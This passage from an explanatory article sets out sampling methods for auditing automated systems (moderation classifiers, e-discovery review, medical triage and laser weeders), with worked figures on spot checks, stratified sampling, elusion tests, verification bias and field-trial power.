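The guarantee is also weak when errors are rare. The possible gap between the target and the expected share of errors that escape is at least 1 divided by the product of the spot-check rate and the expected number of errors. At a spot-check rate of 1%, this minimum is 1 percentage point if 10,000 errors are expected and 20 points if 500 are expected.

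The complaint is also right when the limit is a number of victims, because the number of checks must then grow in proportion to the volume. Suppose a regulator will tolerate no more than 1,000 wrongful removals. For a million removals, that is an error rate of 0.1%, which takes 2,995 checks that find no errors to demonstrate. For a hundred million, it is 0.001%, which takes about 300,000. In both cases, the auditor has to check about 0.3% of the removals.

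Random samples can also miss rare catastrophic errors. If one action in 100,000 is catastrophic, a sample of 3,600 has a 96% chance of containing none, even though a hundred million actions would include about 1,000 of them. Auditors would need to check about 300,000 actions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If they can tell in advance which actions could do extreme harm, they should put those in a separate slice and check far more of them, or all of them.

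An overall error rate can also hide a high error rate in a small group. A language that accounts for 0.5% of removals would get about 18 of the 3,600 checks. If a fifth of its removals were wrong, that would add only 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate. If reviewers found four errors in the 18 checks, the 95% confidence interval for the language's error rate would run from 9% to 45%.

Short-lived faults can go unnoticed in the same way. If the auditor spreads 3,600 checks over a 90-day quarter, each day gets 40. A software fault that pushed the error rate from 2.4% to 10% for one day would produce about four errors in that day's sample instead of one and raise the quarterly rate by less than 0.1 points. Catching it in time requires repeated checks with rules for when to raise the alarm. Insurance Thought Leadership acknowledges that "the problem is not sampling itself." It recommends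 looking for concentrations of errors and increasing review after a model change or a rise in complaints, both of which are better remedies than checking a fixed percentage of decisions.

### Acceptance sampling

Sometimes the auditor only has to decide whether a machine may stay in service. Factories make similar decisions by *acceptance sampling*. An inspector checks a random sample from each batch, or lot, and accepts the lot if the sample contains no more than a set number of defects. The international standard is ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (ISO 2859-1, 2026). Vandenbemden (2026) traces it to the American military standard MIL-STD-105.

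Each plan has an *operating characteristic curve*, which gives the chance of passing at each error rate. For a plan that allows no errors in *n* checks, the chance is (1 − *w*)ⁿ, where *w* is the error rate. The table compares a zero-error plan with one that allows two errors in 630 checks.

| True error rate | Chance of passing: 300 checks, no errors allowed | Chance of passing: 630 checks, two errors allowed |
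|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 97% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 39% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.03% |

The zero-error plan passes a machine with a 0.5% error rate only 22% of the time, but it also fails about a quarter of machines whose error rate is 0.1%. The larger plan is just as likely to fail a machine with a 1% error rate and nearly always passes one at 0.1%, so the main benefit of its 330 extra checks is that fewer good operators fail. Allowing retries weakens either plan. If the operator of the machine with a 0.5% error rate could take the zero-error test four times and report only the best result, the machine would have a 63% chance of passing.

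ISO's standard is for a continuing series of lots from one producer using one production process, which for an automated system would mean one software version. Under its rules, deteriorating quality leads to tightened inspection and eventually to a halt, while consistently good quality allows smaller samples or no checks on some lots.

According to ISO, acceptance sampling is partly meant to put economic and psychological pressure on the producer through the threat of rejection. That could also work on the maker of a weeding machine. But a factory can hold back a rejected lot, whereas by the time a field fails its audit, the machine has already killed the crop plants it mistook for weeds. Unless the system delays its actions, a failed audit can only prevent later mistakes.

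### Paying for subgroups

Agarwal and colleagues note that the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to break down the accuracy of their automated moderation by official language. The EU has 24 official languages, so measuring a 2.4% error rate to within half a percentage point in each takes 24 samples of 3,600 decisions, or about 86,400 checks. At a minute per check, that is 1,440 hours of work, compared with 60 hours for a single overall figure.

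The number of checks needed depends on the error rate, the number of removals and the margin of error. A language with a 5% error rate would need about 7,300 checks for the same margin. One with only 5,000 removals would need about 2,100, because the finite population correction substantially lowers the number at that size, but that is still 42% of its removals. Accepting a margin of one percentage point would cut the total for all 24 languages to about 21,600.

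Dobi and colleagues use one daily sample to produce separate figures by country, age of content and part of the site. This avoids drawing new samples, but each figure's precision still depends on the number of checks in that group. Checking equal numbers in each language is sensible for comparing languages but can make the estimate of the total less precise. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) simulated audits of an AI model's answers to exam questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 checks split equally among the groups, the typical error in the overall accuracy figure was 4.56 percentage points. Splitting them in proportion to group size reduced it to 2.46, slightly better than the roughly 2.8 expected from a simple random sample.

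Checking many groups also produces more false alarms. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that if each group independently has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 39.7% with 20 groups and 92% with 100. To be 95% confident that all 24 language intervals contain the true values, an auditor has to use a higher confidence level for each interval. Keeping the half-point margin then takes about 8,900 checks per language, or 213,000 altogether.

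Using an AI reviewer may not save money, because people still have to measure its error rates. Choi and colleagues paired AI models so that one judged the other's answers, then compared how many human labels each pairing would need with how many a direct human audit of the same precision would need. Even under idealised assumptions, the AI judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only six of 56 pairings on a set of text questions, and in none on a set with images.

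### Errors that come in clusters

The calculations so far assume that the auditor draws actions at random from the whole slice. With a weeding machine, it may be more practical to choose a few passes across a field and check many kills from each. But dust on a lens or low sun can affect every kill in a pass, so the hundredth check from that pass adds less information than the first.

The *design effect* measures the loss. If the auditor checks *m* actions from each pass, and the correlation between errors in the same pass is *ρ*, then

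design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

and dividing the number of checks by this figure gives the number of independent checks they are worth. A correlation of 0.05 sounds small. At an average error rate of 2.4%, it means that the rates of individual passes have a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points, which could come from many nearly perfect passes and a few very bad ones. The table shows what it does to 3,600 checks.

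| Checks per pass | Passes | Design effect | Equivalent independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,600 | 1 | 3,600 |
| 10 | 360 | 1.45 | 2,483 |
| 100 | 36 | 5.95 | 605 |
| 300 | 12 | 15.95 | 226 |

With 100 checks per pass, the margin of error grows from 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points, and getting it back to 0.5 would take about 21,400 checks from 214 passes. Checking more kills in the original 36 passes would barely help. At this correlation, one pass can't provide more information than 20 independent checks, however many kills the reviewers examine, so 36 passes can't provide more than 720 would. The auditor should spread the work over more passes and check fewer kills in each. Moderation systems also have clusters, such as copies of the same picture. So do triage systems, where one clinic may take all its photographs with the same badly adjusted lens.

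The auditor rarely knows the correlation in advance but can estimate the uncertainty from the results. ReStore, an online collection of training materials for researchers, describes a method that uses only the variation in results between clusters. For a weeding machine, the auditor would calculate an error rate for each pass and work out the margin of error from the spread of those rates. As long as the chosen passes are a small share of all passes, that spread includes the uncertainty from checking only some of the kills in each.

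## Estimating what the machine missed

An auditor can find wrongful actions by sampling the items a machine acted on, but finding missed actions requires sampling the items it left alone. This is easy in the hypothetical weed field, where a fifth of the plants still standing are weeds. On a platform, the missed violations are rare among millions of permitted posts, so a random sample would contain few of them.

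Suppose a moderation system removes 31,000 posts in a month, 30,000 of them correctly, and leaves 10 million up. If 0.1% of the posts left up break the rules, the system has missed 10,000 violations. It has caught 30,000 of 40,000, a recall of 75%. A random sample of 1,000 removals would contain about 32 wrongful ones, while a random sample of 1,000 posts left up would contain, on average, one violation.

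With 10,000 checks, the auditor can expect to find about ten violations, each of which stands for 1,000 in the estimate. The standard error of the estimated total is

*N* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = 10,000,000 × √(0.001 × 0.999 / 10,000) ≈ 3,160

or nearly a third of the true number. Even if the auditor knows the 30,000 right removals exactly, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 65% to 89%.

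### Looking where violations are likely

*Stratified sampling* can give a more precise estimate from the same number of checks. A classifier scores every untouched post, and the auditor divides the posts into strata by score. Reviewers check a random sample from each stratum, and the auditor multiplies each stratum's violation rate by its size and adds up the results. Wei and colleagues point out that a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, because people judge every sampled post.

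The best way to divide the checks is *Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. If stratum *h* has *N*ₕ posts and a violation rate of *p*ₕ, it gets

*n*ₕ = *n* × *N*ₕ*σ*ₕ / Σ*N*ₖ*σ*ₖ, where *σ*ₕ = √(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ))

and the standard error of the total becomes Σ*N*ₖ*σ*ₖ / √*n*. Large strata get more checks, and so do strata where the answer varies more from post to post.

Suppose the top-scored 1% of posts (100,000) contains half of the missed violations. The violation rate is 5% in this group and about 0.05% in the other 9.9 million posts. The table compares this case with a simple random sample and with a better classifier, whose top 1% contains 90% of the missed violations.

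| Design, with 10,000 checks | Checks in the top 1% | Standard error of the total missed | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 100 | 3,160 | 65% to 89% |
| Stratified, top 1% holds half | 892 | 2,440 | 67% to 85% |
| Stratified, top 1% holds 90% | 2,234 | 1,280 | 71% to 80% |

Most of the checks still go to the low-scored posts, because they account for 91% of the remaining variance when the top 1% holds half of the violations. If reviewers checked all 100,000 top-scored posts as well as the 9,108 low-scored ones, the standard error would fall only from 2,440 to about 2,330. Dividing the 10,000 checks equally between the two strata would raise the standard error to 3,160, no better than a simple random sample.

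Most of the uncertainty comes from violations that the classifier passes with high confidence, such as a slur in a spelling absent from its training data. Even with the better classifier, 1,000 of these violations remain among the 9.9 million low-scored posts. The 7,766 checks of those posts would find 0.8 violations on average, and each one found would add about 1,275 to the estimate. Nearly half of such samples would contain no violations, giving an estimate of zero for the low-scored posts, although by the rule of three they could contain up to about 3,800.

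Stratifying also helps little when the strata are similar. *AB/BA analysis* (2022), a paper on software that listens for a spoken keyword, divides recordings by whether two models agree. In its worked example, the models disagree on 10% of recordings, and the expected false-alarm rate is 20% for those recordings and 5% for the rest. Neyman allocation assigns 17% of the checks to the disagreements, which, by its formula, reduces the variance by only about 8%.

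### A simulation and six Reddit communities

Neyman allocation requires the violation rate in each stratum, which the auditor does not know in advance. Wei and colleagues tested a practical substitute on 1.7 million comments from news sites. At least ten people had already labelled each comment for toxicity, so the researchers could hide the labels and count how many each method needed.

They built a crude moderation system that removed comments containing any of ten words. It removed 57,000 comments, of which 58% were toxic, and caught only a third of all toxic comments (its recall). Its accuracy, the share of its decisions that were right, was still nearly 95%, because most comments were harmless and it left them alone. Among the comments it passed, 4.1% were toxic. The task was to estimate that 4.1% to within a fifth of its value with 95% confidence, which would place recall between 29%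 and 38%.

A simple random sample needed 2,247 labels. For the stratified version, the researchers trained a language model on 100,000 other comments, used it to score the comments that had passed the filter, and sorted these by score into eight equal-sized bins. They labelled a pilot sample of 50 comments from each bin to estimate its violation rate, then used the estimates to allocate the remaining labels. This took about 940 labels in total, 58% fewer than the simple random sample. With a much simpler classifier based on single words, the stratified version took 1,242 labels. With ideal bins and perfect knowledge of the rates, it would have taken 353.

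The researchers recommend using bins that hold equal numbers of items rather than bins that cover equal ranges of scores, and running a pilot to allocate the checks rather than splitting them equally. The auditor must judge how large the pilot should be. When violations are common, a large pilot wastes labels. When they are rare, a larger pilot improves the allocation, but extra bins do not. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a pilot of 400 comments spread over eight equal bins would contain a violation only about a third of the time. An auditor would then do better to take the starting rates from earlier audits.

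Wei and colleagues then estimated how many personal attacks moderators removed in six Reddit communities in December 2022. They collected up to 100,000 comments per community from randomly chosen threads. An annotator labelled 400 visible comments from each community, 50 from each of eight bins. At about 600 comments an hour, each community took about 40 minutes. The last two columns of the table give the number of checks needed to estimate the rate of attacks to within a fifth.

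| Community | Attacks among visible comments | Comments removed | Recall, at most | Checks, random | Checks, stratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 7.00% | 0.77% | 9.9% | 1,401 | 1,033 |
| AskReddit | 4.75% | 0.70% | 12.9% | 2,142 | 1,425 |
| World of Warcraft | 4.25% | 0.75% | 15.0% | 2,455 | 2,078 |
| PC gaming | 4.00% | 0.89% | 18.2% | 2,567 | 1,488 |
| Sex | 3.00% | 2.06% | 40.7% | 3,556 | 2,477 |
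| Legal advice | 1.50% | 7.65% | 83.6% | 7,591 | 5,027 |

The savings of 15% to 42% are smaller than in the simulation. One likely reason is that the classifier was trained on data from a seventh community, where insults may take different forms.

Counting every removed comment as a personal attack inflates recall most in the legal advice community, whose moderators also remove many off-topic comments. If only a fifth of the comments they removed were attacks, recall would be about 52%.

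The paper's confidence intervals are also too narrow. The 1.5% estimate for legal advice comes from six attacks in 400 comments, which gives a Wilson interval of about 0.7% to 3.2%. The paper reports 1.25% to 1.75%, although by its own calculation a margin that small would take about 5,000 checks. Stratification narrows the interval, but not nearly that much. The difference between politics and legal advice is still far too large to be due to sampling error.

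### The elusion test

Lawyers face the same problem when they search for evidence. In an American lawsuit, each side has to hand over the documents that the other side has validly requested, and software often sorts the relevant ones from millions of others. To estimate *elusion*, the share of discarded documents that are relevant, the lawyers check a random sample of them.

A low elusion rate does not imply high recall, because the discard pile may be very large. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that discards 900,000 of a million documents with an elusion rate of 5%. The review misses 45,000 relevant documents and finds 55,000, so its recall is 55%.

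The auditor therefore has to convert the rate into a number of missed items and compare that with the number found, and the resulting estimate can have a wide margin of error. In another example from Ahmadia and colleagues, reviewers find ten relevant documents in a sample of 1,500 discards. The estimated recall is 67%, with a confidence interval of 41% to 83%. Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats the total number of relevant documents as known when it was only estimated from an earlier sample. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, calculate that even a sample of 1,600 with no misses allows an elusion rate of up to 0.23%. At that rate, the 10 million untouched posts on the invented platform would include 23,000 missed violations.

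The elusion test also fails when relevant items are lost somewhere other than the discard pile. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of review methods on 45,004 documents from an archive of opioid litigation. In one method, software chose which documents a team of 24 people would read and learned from their decisions. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that the team's elusion test found no relevant documents among the discards, giving a recall of 100%. When an expert reviewed a random sample of the whole collection without knowing the earlier verdicts, the estimated recall was 64%. The team had read the missing documents and wrongly marked them irrelevant, so they were never in the pile that the test sampled. The expert found only 73 relevant documents in a sample of 1,000, so the interval for recall is wide, at roughly 53% to 74%, but still far below 100%.

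*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, cites a 2024 comparison by O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues in which elusion samples overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points in several reviews. The article's author advises plaintiffs, who benefit from more thorough searches, but the Redgrave result supports the same conclusion. A platform that sampled only the posts its classifier had passed would similarly miss posts that the classifier flagged and a human moderator wrongly cleared.

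### Combining machine labels with human ones

An AI judge can label all 10 million untouched posts, but it makes mistakes. *Prediction-powered inference* uses a small random sample of human labels to correct for them. With labels of 1 for a violation and 0 for a permitted post, the estimated violation rate is

*λ* × (average machine label) + average of (human label − *λ* × machine label)

where the first average covers the posts that only the machine has labelled and the second covers those that people have labelled too. If *λ* is 1, the first term is the violation rate according to the machine, and the second, which *Local Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) calls the rectifier, is the correction. If the machine flags 0.2% of posts and the human sample shows that this is 0.1 percentage points too high, the estimate is 0.1%. Setting *λ* to 0 ignores the machine.

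Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues showed in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) that the method gives valid confidence intervals without assumptions about the machine, and that better predictions make the intervals narrower. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any fixed *λ*, and a well-chosen *λ* makes it at least as precise as one based on the human labels alone.

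The gain can be small when violations are rare. Suppose the untouched posts contain 10,000 violations, and the AI judge flags 8,000 of them along with 12,000 harmless posts. Counting the 2,000 violations it misses, the judge makes 14,000 mistakes. With 10,000 random human checks, the standard error is about 3,160 without the judge and 3,740 with it if *λ* is set to 1. The best *λ*, about 0.4, reduces the standard error to 2,610, but the auditor would have to choose *λ* from a sample containing about ten violations.

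Splitting the posts into flagged and unflagged strata using the same machine labels would give a standard error of about 1,510. A random sample of 10,000 posts includes only about 20 flagged ones, whereas a sample drawn with Neyman allocation would include about 650.

Prediction-powered inference produces wrong estimates when the human-checked posts are not a random sample of the posts the estimate covers. An auditor who reuses last month's correction after spammers have changed their wording will get a biased estimate, and the confidence interval will not reflect the bias. Mistakes by the human reviewers also carry over into the estimate.

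### Cases that somebody happened to check

Existing records often contain thousands of checked cases, but these aren't a random sample, because people usually had a reason to check them. A doctor orders a biopsy because a scan looks bad, and a moderator opens a post because someone complained. The distortion that comes from using them as one is called *verification bias*. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found it in 54% of them.

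Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example of 500 people scanned for cancer. Most of those with abnormal scans have a biopsy, but only a tenth of those with normal scans do.

| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 400 |
| Biopsied | 75 | 40 |
| Biopsied and found to have cancer | 50 | 5 |
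| Estimated cancers among all | 67 | 50 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. The *Begg-Greenes correction* applies the cancer rate among biopsied people with each scan result to everyone with that result. The rate is two thirds for abnormal scans and one eighth for normal scans, which gives an estimated 67 cancers among the 100 people with abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 with normal scans. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%. The correction also raises the specificity from 58% to 91%.

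The correction assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy, so the people biopsied are typical of others with the same result. Suppose instead that doctors chose the 40 people with normal scans because they looked ill, and that only 2.5% of the other 360 had cancer. The scan would then have missed 14 cancers, and its true sensitivity would be about 83%. The auditor could not detect this from the table. If the records show what else influenced the decision to biopsy, the auditor can group people by those factors as well as by scan result. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version for prostate screening in which the decision depends on three tests.

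Even when the assumption holds, the correction is unstable if the checks find few misses. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%, compared with 87% for one cancer and 100% for none. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it had no false negatives. One false negative would have lowered the figure to 70%.

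In the related *selective-labels problem*, the decision determines whether anyone learns the right answer. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would have failed to return only if the judge releases that defendant. D’Amour (2025) writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the decision system people are trying to improve. In medical triage, this makes wrongful discharges harder to count than missed ones, because doctors examine the healthy patients whom the machine keeps in the urgent queue but may never again see the patients it discharges.

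The problem is worse if the decision-maker knew something missing from the records, such as how a defendant behaved in court. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the data may then support only a range of answers. To get a single figure, the analyst has to assume that the records contain everything relevant to the choice and that every kind of case had some chance of being observed.

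*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes using differences between judges to work around missing outcomes. The method starts with the defendants released by a lenient judge, whose outcomes are known, and has the algorithm choose which of them to detain until its release rate matches that of a stricter judge. It then compares how many of the defendants released by the algorithm and by the stricter judge fail to return to court. This requires decision-makers who differ in leniency but see similar cases. Identical copies of a weeder, or of a classifier with the same threshold, don't differ in this way.

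### Checking a random share of everything

The auditor can avoid these assumptions by sending a small random share of all items for a full check, regardless of what the machine decided or whether anyone complained. Because chance determines which items get checked, they are typical of the whole. The share can vary between groups, such as a larger share of high-scored posts, as long as every item has some chance of selection and the auditor weights the results to correct for the different shares.

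Grossman and Cormack propose such a design for legal documents. Checkers review 400 documents that the search selected to hand over, 400 that human reviewers rejected and 1,600 that the software excluded, shuffled together so that nobody knows which group a document came from. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) stress in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* that the checkers' judgements must be independent of the process under test. Courts have begun to require sampling of this kind. ACEDS reports that in 2025 a judge in litigation over insulin prices rejected a defendant's plan to use only an elusion sample and ordered the defendant to sample the full set of documents.

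When the machine's action destroys the evidence, the full check has to happen before the action or rely on a record saved beforehand. In triage, a hospital can randomly select some of the patients the machine would discharge and have a dermatologist see them anyway. If the machine cleared 195,000 NHS patients for discharge each year, checking 1% of them would take 1,950 appointments. If the dermatologists found no cancers in that sample, the auditor could be 95% confident that at most about 0.15% of all the patients cleared for discharge had cancer.

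## Measuring a weeding machine in the field

A weeding machine destroys the plants an auditor would want to examine, so the auditor has to start work before the machine arrives. The usual method is a field trial, which compares plots the machine has weeded with plots it has not.

### How the machines find and hit plants

A laser weeder lights the soil brightly to remove shadows, photographs the plants, and heats each weed's growing point with a laser until the cells burst. Because the machine keeps moving, it has to correct for the time that image processing and aiming take, as *A Review of Robotic Weeding Modalities for Site-Specific Weed Management* explains. At one mile an hour, an uncorrected delay of ten milliseconds puts the beam 4.5 millimetres off target, which can be enough to miss a seedling's growing point.

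Operators of Carbon Robotics' LaserWeeder choose the crop on a tablet, and the machine shoots whatever it does not identify as that crop, according to Western Growers' *Specialty Row Crop Farms Cut Weeding Costs by ~40% with Laser Weeding* (2024). It will therefore shoot any crop plant it fails to recognise. At Braga Fresh, a Californian farm, the lasers at first hit the arugula because its varieties look so different from one another at different growth stages. Carbon Robotics took a day and a half to identify the farm's varieties and update the model.

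*From Conventional to Connected* (Besancon and Sosnoskie, 2025) divides camera- and sensor-guided sprayers into "green on brown" and "green on green". A green-on-brown sprayer sprays any living plant. The Weed-IT, for example, shines blue light on the ground and sprays wherever chlorophyll glows in response. A green-on-green sprayer, such as Verdant Robotics' Aim and Apply, uses cameras and AI to tell weeds from the crop.

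The Weed-IT injured grapevines less than ordinary spraying in a band along the row. Early in the season, it injured blueberries more than band spraying did, because blueberry bushes grow new shoots from the base and the sensor cannot distinguish these from weeds. A trial in grapes alone would have missed this harm.

### What counts as a kill

A claim that a machine kills 99% of weeds could be based on several different counts. Suppose researchers mark 1,000 weeds before the machine passes, then check what happened to each one.

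| What happened to the weed | Number of weeds | Apparent success rate if only failures up to this row count |
|---|---|---|
| The machine did not recognise it | 40 | 96% |
| The machine recognised it but had no time to shoot | 20 | 94% |
| The laser fired but missed the growing point | 30 | 91% |
| The laser hit it, but it grew back | 50 | 86% |
| It died | 860 | |

If another 100 weeds sprout in the same ground over the next two weeks, someone who simply counts the plants will find 240 and conclude that the machine removed 76%, a fifth percentage for the same pass.

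The causes matter because they have different remedies. More training images may help a machine that mistakes weeds for crop plants, but they will not improve its aim. If weeds grow back, the grower may need a longer pulse or an earlier pass.

*Real‐World Deployment of a Dynamic Selective LASER Weeding System Using Multispectral Imagery* (Wane, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a prototype in the laboratory and then in a commercial lettuce field in Ely, England. In the laboratory, the researchers ran pictures of weeds along a conveyor, and the laser hit 125 of 126, or 99.2%. This tested only the laser's aim, because they had limited the number of weeds so that it had time for all of them. In the field, each gap between lettuces had an average of 25 weeds, and five remained after one pass, a success rate of 80% (95% confidence interval 63% to 92%). The researchers saw damage at the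 growing points and inferred that the weeds would not grow back. The system could not detect weeds under the lettuce leaves.

Even 80% is hard to reconcile with the machine's speed. Each weed took about 0.6 seconds, and the machine advanced from one lettuce to the next in three seconds, so it could keep up with only about five weeds per gap unless one pulse hit several. If only one gap was weedy, it would stay under the hood for 9.5 seconds, long enough to treat about 15 weeds. The paper calls the trial a feasibility demonstration.

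Counting weeds too soon after treatment can miss survivors and regrowth. Besancon and Sosnoskie describe using a machine that kills weeds with electricity in a soybean field full of foxtail, a grass. Within a day they thought they had done a great job, but by the end of the season it was clear that grasses were harder to control than upright broadleaf weeds.

### Laying out a trial

In a randomised block trial, researchers divide a field into blocks with fairly uniform soil and weeds, split each block into plots and randomly assign a treatment to each plot. Some plots stay untreated to show how many weeds would have sprouted or died anyway. A crew weeds others by hand to show how the crop grows without competition from weeds. Hand-weeding can also damage the crop, so for the first two weeks the untreated plots better show how many crop seedlings die naturally.

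The machine's wheels can also harm the crop. Western Growers put the combined weight of the LaserWeeder and its tractor at over 20,000 pounds (about nine tonnes). Driving the machine over a few plots with the lasers switched off would separate the effect of the wheels from that of the lasers.

The researchers place frames at random positions within each plot and count the weeds of each species inside them before treatment and again one to two weeks later. They also record the positions of individual weeds and crop plants so they can tell surviving plants from new ones and notice when a seedling has vanished. A map or an overhead photograph is safer for this than coloured sticks, which might confuse the machine's cameras. The people counting should not know which treatment a plot received, although burn marks may reveal it.

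The researchers also need to know which weeds the machine targeted, so that they can measure recognition separately from killing. Siemens (2022), of the University of Arizona, proposed measuring the percentages of weeds targeted and controlled for each species. An inspection on the day of treatment can then show which shots missed. For a sprayer, dye in the tank marks the plants the spray reached.

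University of California researchers followed much of this layout in a 2023 spinach trial in Salinas. Growing Produce's *Auto Weeders Becoming Potent New Tools in Vegetable Fields* describes how they sowed on 31 May, ran a LaserWeeder on 13 June and counted weeds before and after. On 6 July they timed the hand-weeding. The trial had an untreated control and four replicates, according to UC ANR's *Physical & Chemical Weed Control in Lettuce, Onion & Spinach* (2024). The laser and a herbicide each reduced weed numbers and hand-weeding time, and using both reduced them most.

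Hand-weeding time is a useful measure because growers pay for it. Braga Fresh found the LaserWeeder very effective, but follow-up hand weeding cost $282 an acre, compared with $900 before the farm had the machine.

Results can vary widely even when researchers use the same method. In lettuce, the Californian team counted weeds in a 15-centimetre band centred on the crop row. The Stout Smart Cultivator, which uses cameras to guide its knives around the crop, removed between 53% and 99% of the weeds there, so a seller could truthfully advertise 99%. The FarmWise Titan, a competing machine, removed 32% to 69% on commercial farms and 91% at a different site. An ordinary cultivator removed 67% at that site and none on the commercial farms, so the 91% partly reflects an easier task.

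### The Rutgers–Cornell trials

Thierry Besançon of Rutgers and Lynn Sosnoskie of Cornell ran three laser weeding trials on beet, spinach and pea in New Jersey and New York in 2024. They compared a Carbon Robotics machine with standard herbicides at the label rate and with untreated plots. Sosnoskie's plots were about 30 metres long, according to War Against Weeds' *Laser Weeding* (2024), a podcast interview with both researchers. Carbon Robotics provided the machine, a demonstration unit with eight lasers, and someone from the company operated it during at least one session.

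*Lasers match common herbicides at zapping weeds* (2025) reports that, compared with untreated plots, laser weeding reduced the area covered by weeds by at least 45%, the number of weeds by at least 66%, and their total mass at the end of the season by at least 97%. If the last two minimums came from the same trial, the remaining weeds weighed less than a tenth as much, on average, as those in untreated plots. A grower may care most about the 97% because small weeds compete less with the crop, but it measures the reduction in mass, not the share of weeds killed.

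The laser controlled upright weeds such as common lambsquarters and common ragweed at least as well as the herbicides. In New York it did worse on annual grasses, whose growing points are protected, and on purslane, which kept emerging after the machine had passed. The position of each weed matters because the purslane result partly reflects these later weeds.

Crop stunting did not exceed 1%. Rutgers (2026) summarises the two researchers' work since 2024 and reports crop injury of about 1% in pea and 2–3% in spinach and beet. The higher figures may cover later trials or kinds of injury other than stunting. Neither the stunting figure nor the injury figures measure the share of crop plants killed, since a plot can lose some seedlings while the rest grow normally.

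The crop's mass was at least 30% greater where laser weeding replaced herbicides. This is good evidence that growers of these crops may do better with the laser, but it is only weak evidence that the laser spares every crop plant, because the herbicides held the crop back. Sosnoskie describes a downpour in New York followed by heat that crusted the soil. The beets and spinach in the laser-only plots had already come up, while those in the herbicide plots were stunted and fewer had emerged. If a laser killed 3% of the crop and the survivors grew no larger to compensate, an advantage that would have been 34% would still measure 30%. Hand-weeded plots are a better comparison for finding such a loss.

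### Yields, settings and makers' figures

Aim and Apply gives an even clearer example of how yield can hide a failure to control weeds. In a 2025 spinach trial in New Jersey, Besançon applied the same herbicide either over the whole plot or only to the weeds the machine detected. Spraying the whole plot stunted the spinach by 40%, compared with 3% for targeted spraying. Where he had used no other herbicide first, targeted spraying left as much weed cover as doing nothing, yet the spinach yielded more than under full spraying.

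A sprayer trial also has to report the machine's sensitivity setting, because a higher threshold leaves more weeds unsprayed, as Avent and colleagues found with See & Spray. Growers can change this setting, so a single figure for missed weeds would describe the machine's performance at only one setting.

Carbon Robotics' *Laser Weeding Results* quotes the Rutgers–Cornell figures for stunting and crop growth but omits the weaker control of purslane and grasses. The page also advertises a "10–50% Yield Increase" from Western Growers' case study. That range comes from one farm company, Triangle Farms, where the increase was usually 10% to 15%. Its former president explained that the farm used to leave some weedy fields unharvested. The gain is real for the farm, but it does not measure how many weeds the machine killed or crop plants it spared.

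Independent observers have also reported very good results. Colquhoun (2025), a weed scientist in Wisconsin, tested a LaserWeeder on a commercial onion farm, in plots about half a mile long. He reported nearly 100% weed control after four passes, and yields up to 31% higher with the new machines than with six herbicide applications. Carbon Robotics' *Laser Weeding in Onions* gives a similar gain, with 207,000 bulbs harvested after laser weeding and 158,000 after herbicides. But Colquhoun's team left yellow nutsedge alone because shooting it slowed the machine too much. Researchers should set the list of target weeds before the trial, because it determines whether those plants count as missed actions.

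### Why "no crop damage" is weak evidence

Besançon said he never saw a crop plant burned by the laser, and Wane and colleagues observed no laser damage to the crop in their single pass. The strength of such evidence depends on how many plants were examined. If someone checks 50 seedlings and finds no burns, then by the rule of three, the true loss could still be as high as 6%.

Comparing death rates is harder still, because seedlings also die of drought, insects and disease. Suppose 2.4% of the marked seedlings die within two weeks in untreated plots, and 3.0% in laser-weeded plots. The extra 0.6 percentage points would be 1,200 plants in the hypothetical field of 200,000. With 1,000 marked seedlings in each group, the researchers would expect 24 deaths in the untreated group and 30 in the laser-weeded group. With those counts, the 95% confidence interval for the machine's effect would run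 from 0.8 percentage points fewer deaths to 2.0 points more, so the result would be compatible with both no harm and a loss of 4,000 plants.

The number of seedlings needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two death rates. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The table assumes that 2.4% of untreated seedlings die.

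| Deaths among treated seedlings | Extra deaths (percentage points) | Power with 1,000 seedlings per group | Seedlings per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0% | 0.6 | 13% | about 11,400 |
| 3.4% | 1.0 | 27% | about 4,400 |
| 4.4% | 2.0 | 70% | about 1,300 |

A trial with 1,000 seedlings per group would miss the 0.6-point loss about seven times in eight. A real trial would need more than 11,400 per group, because plants in the same plot share conditions and their deaths cluster.

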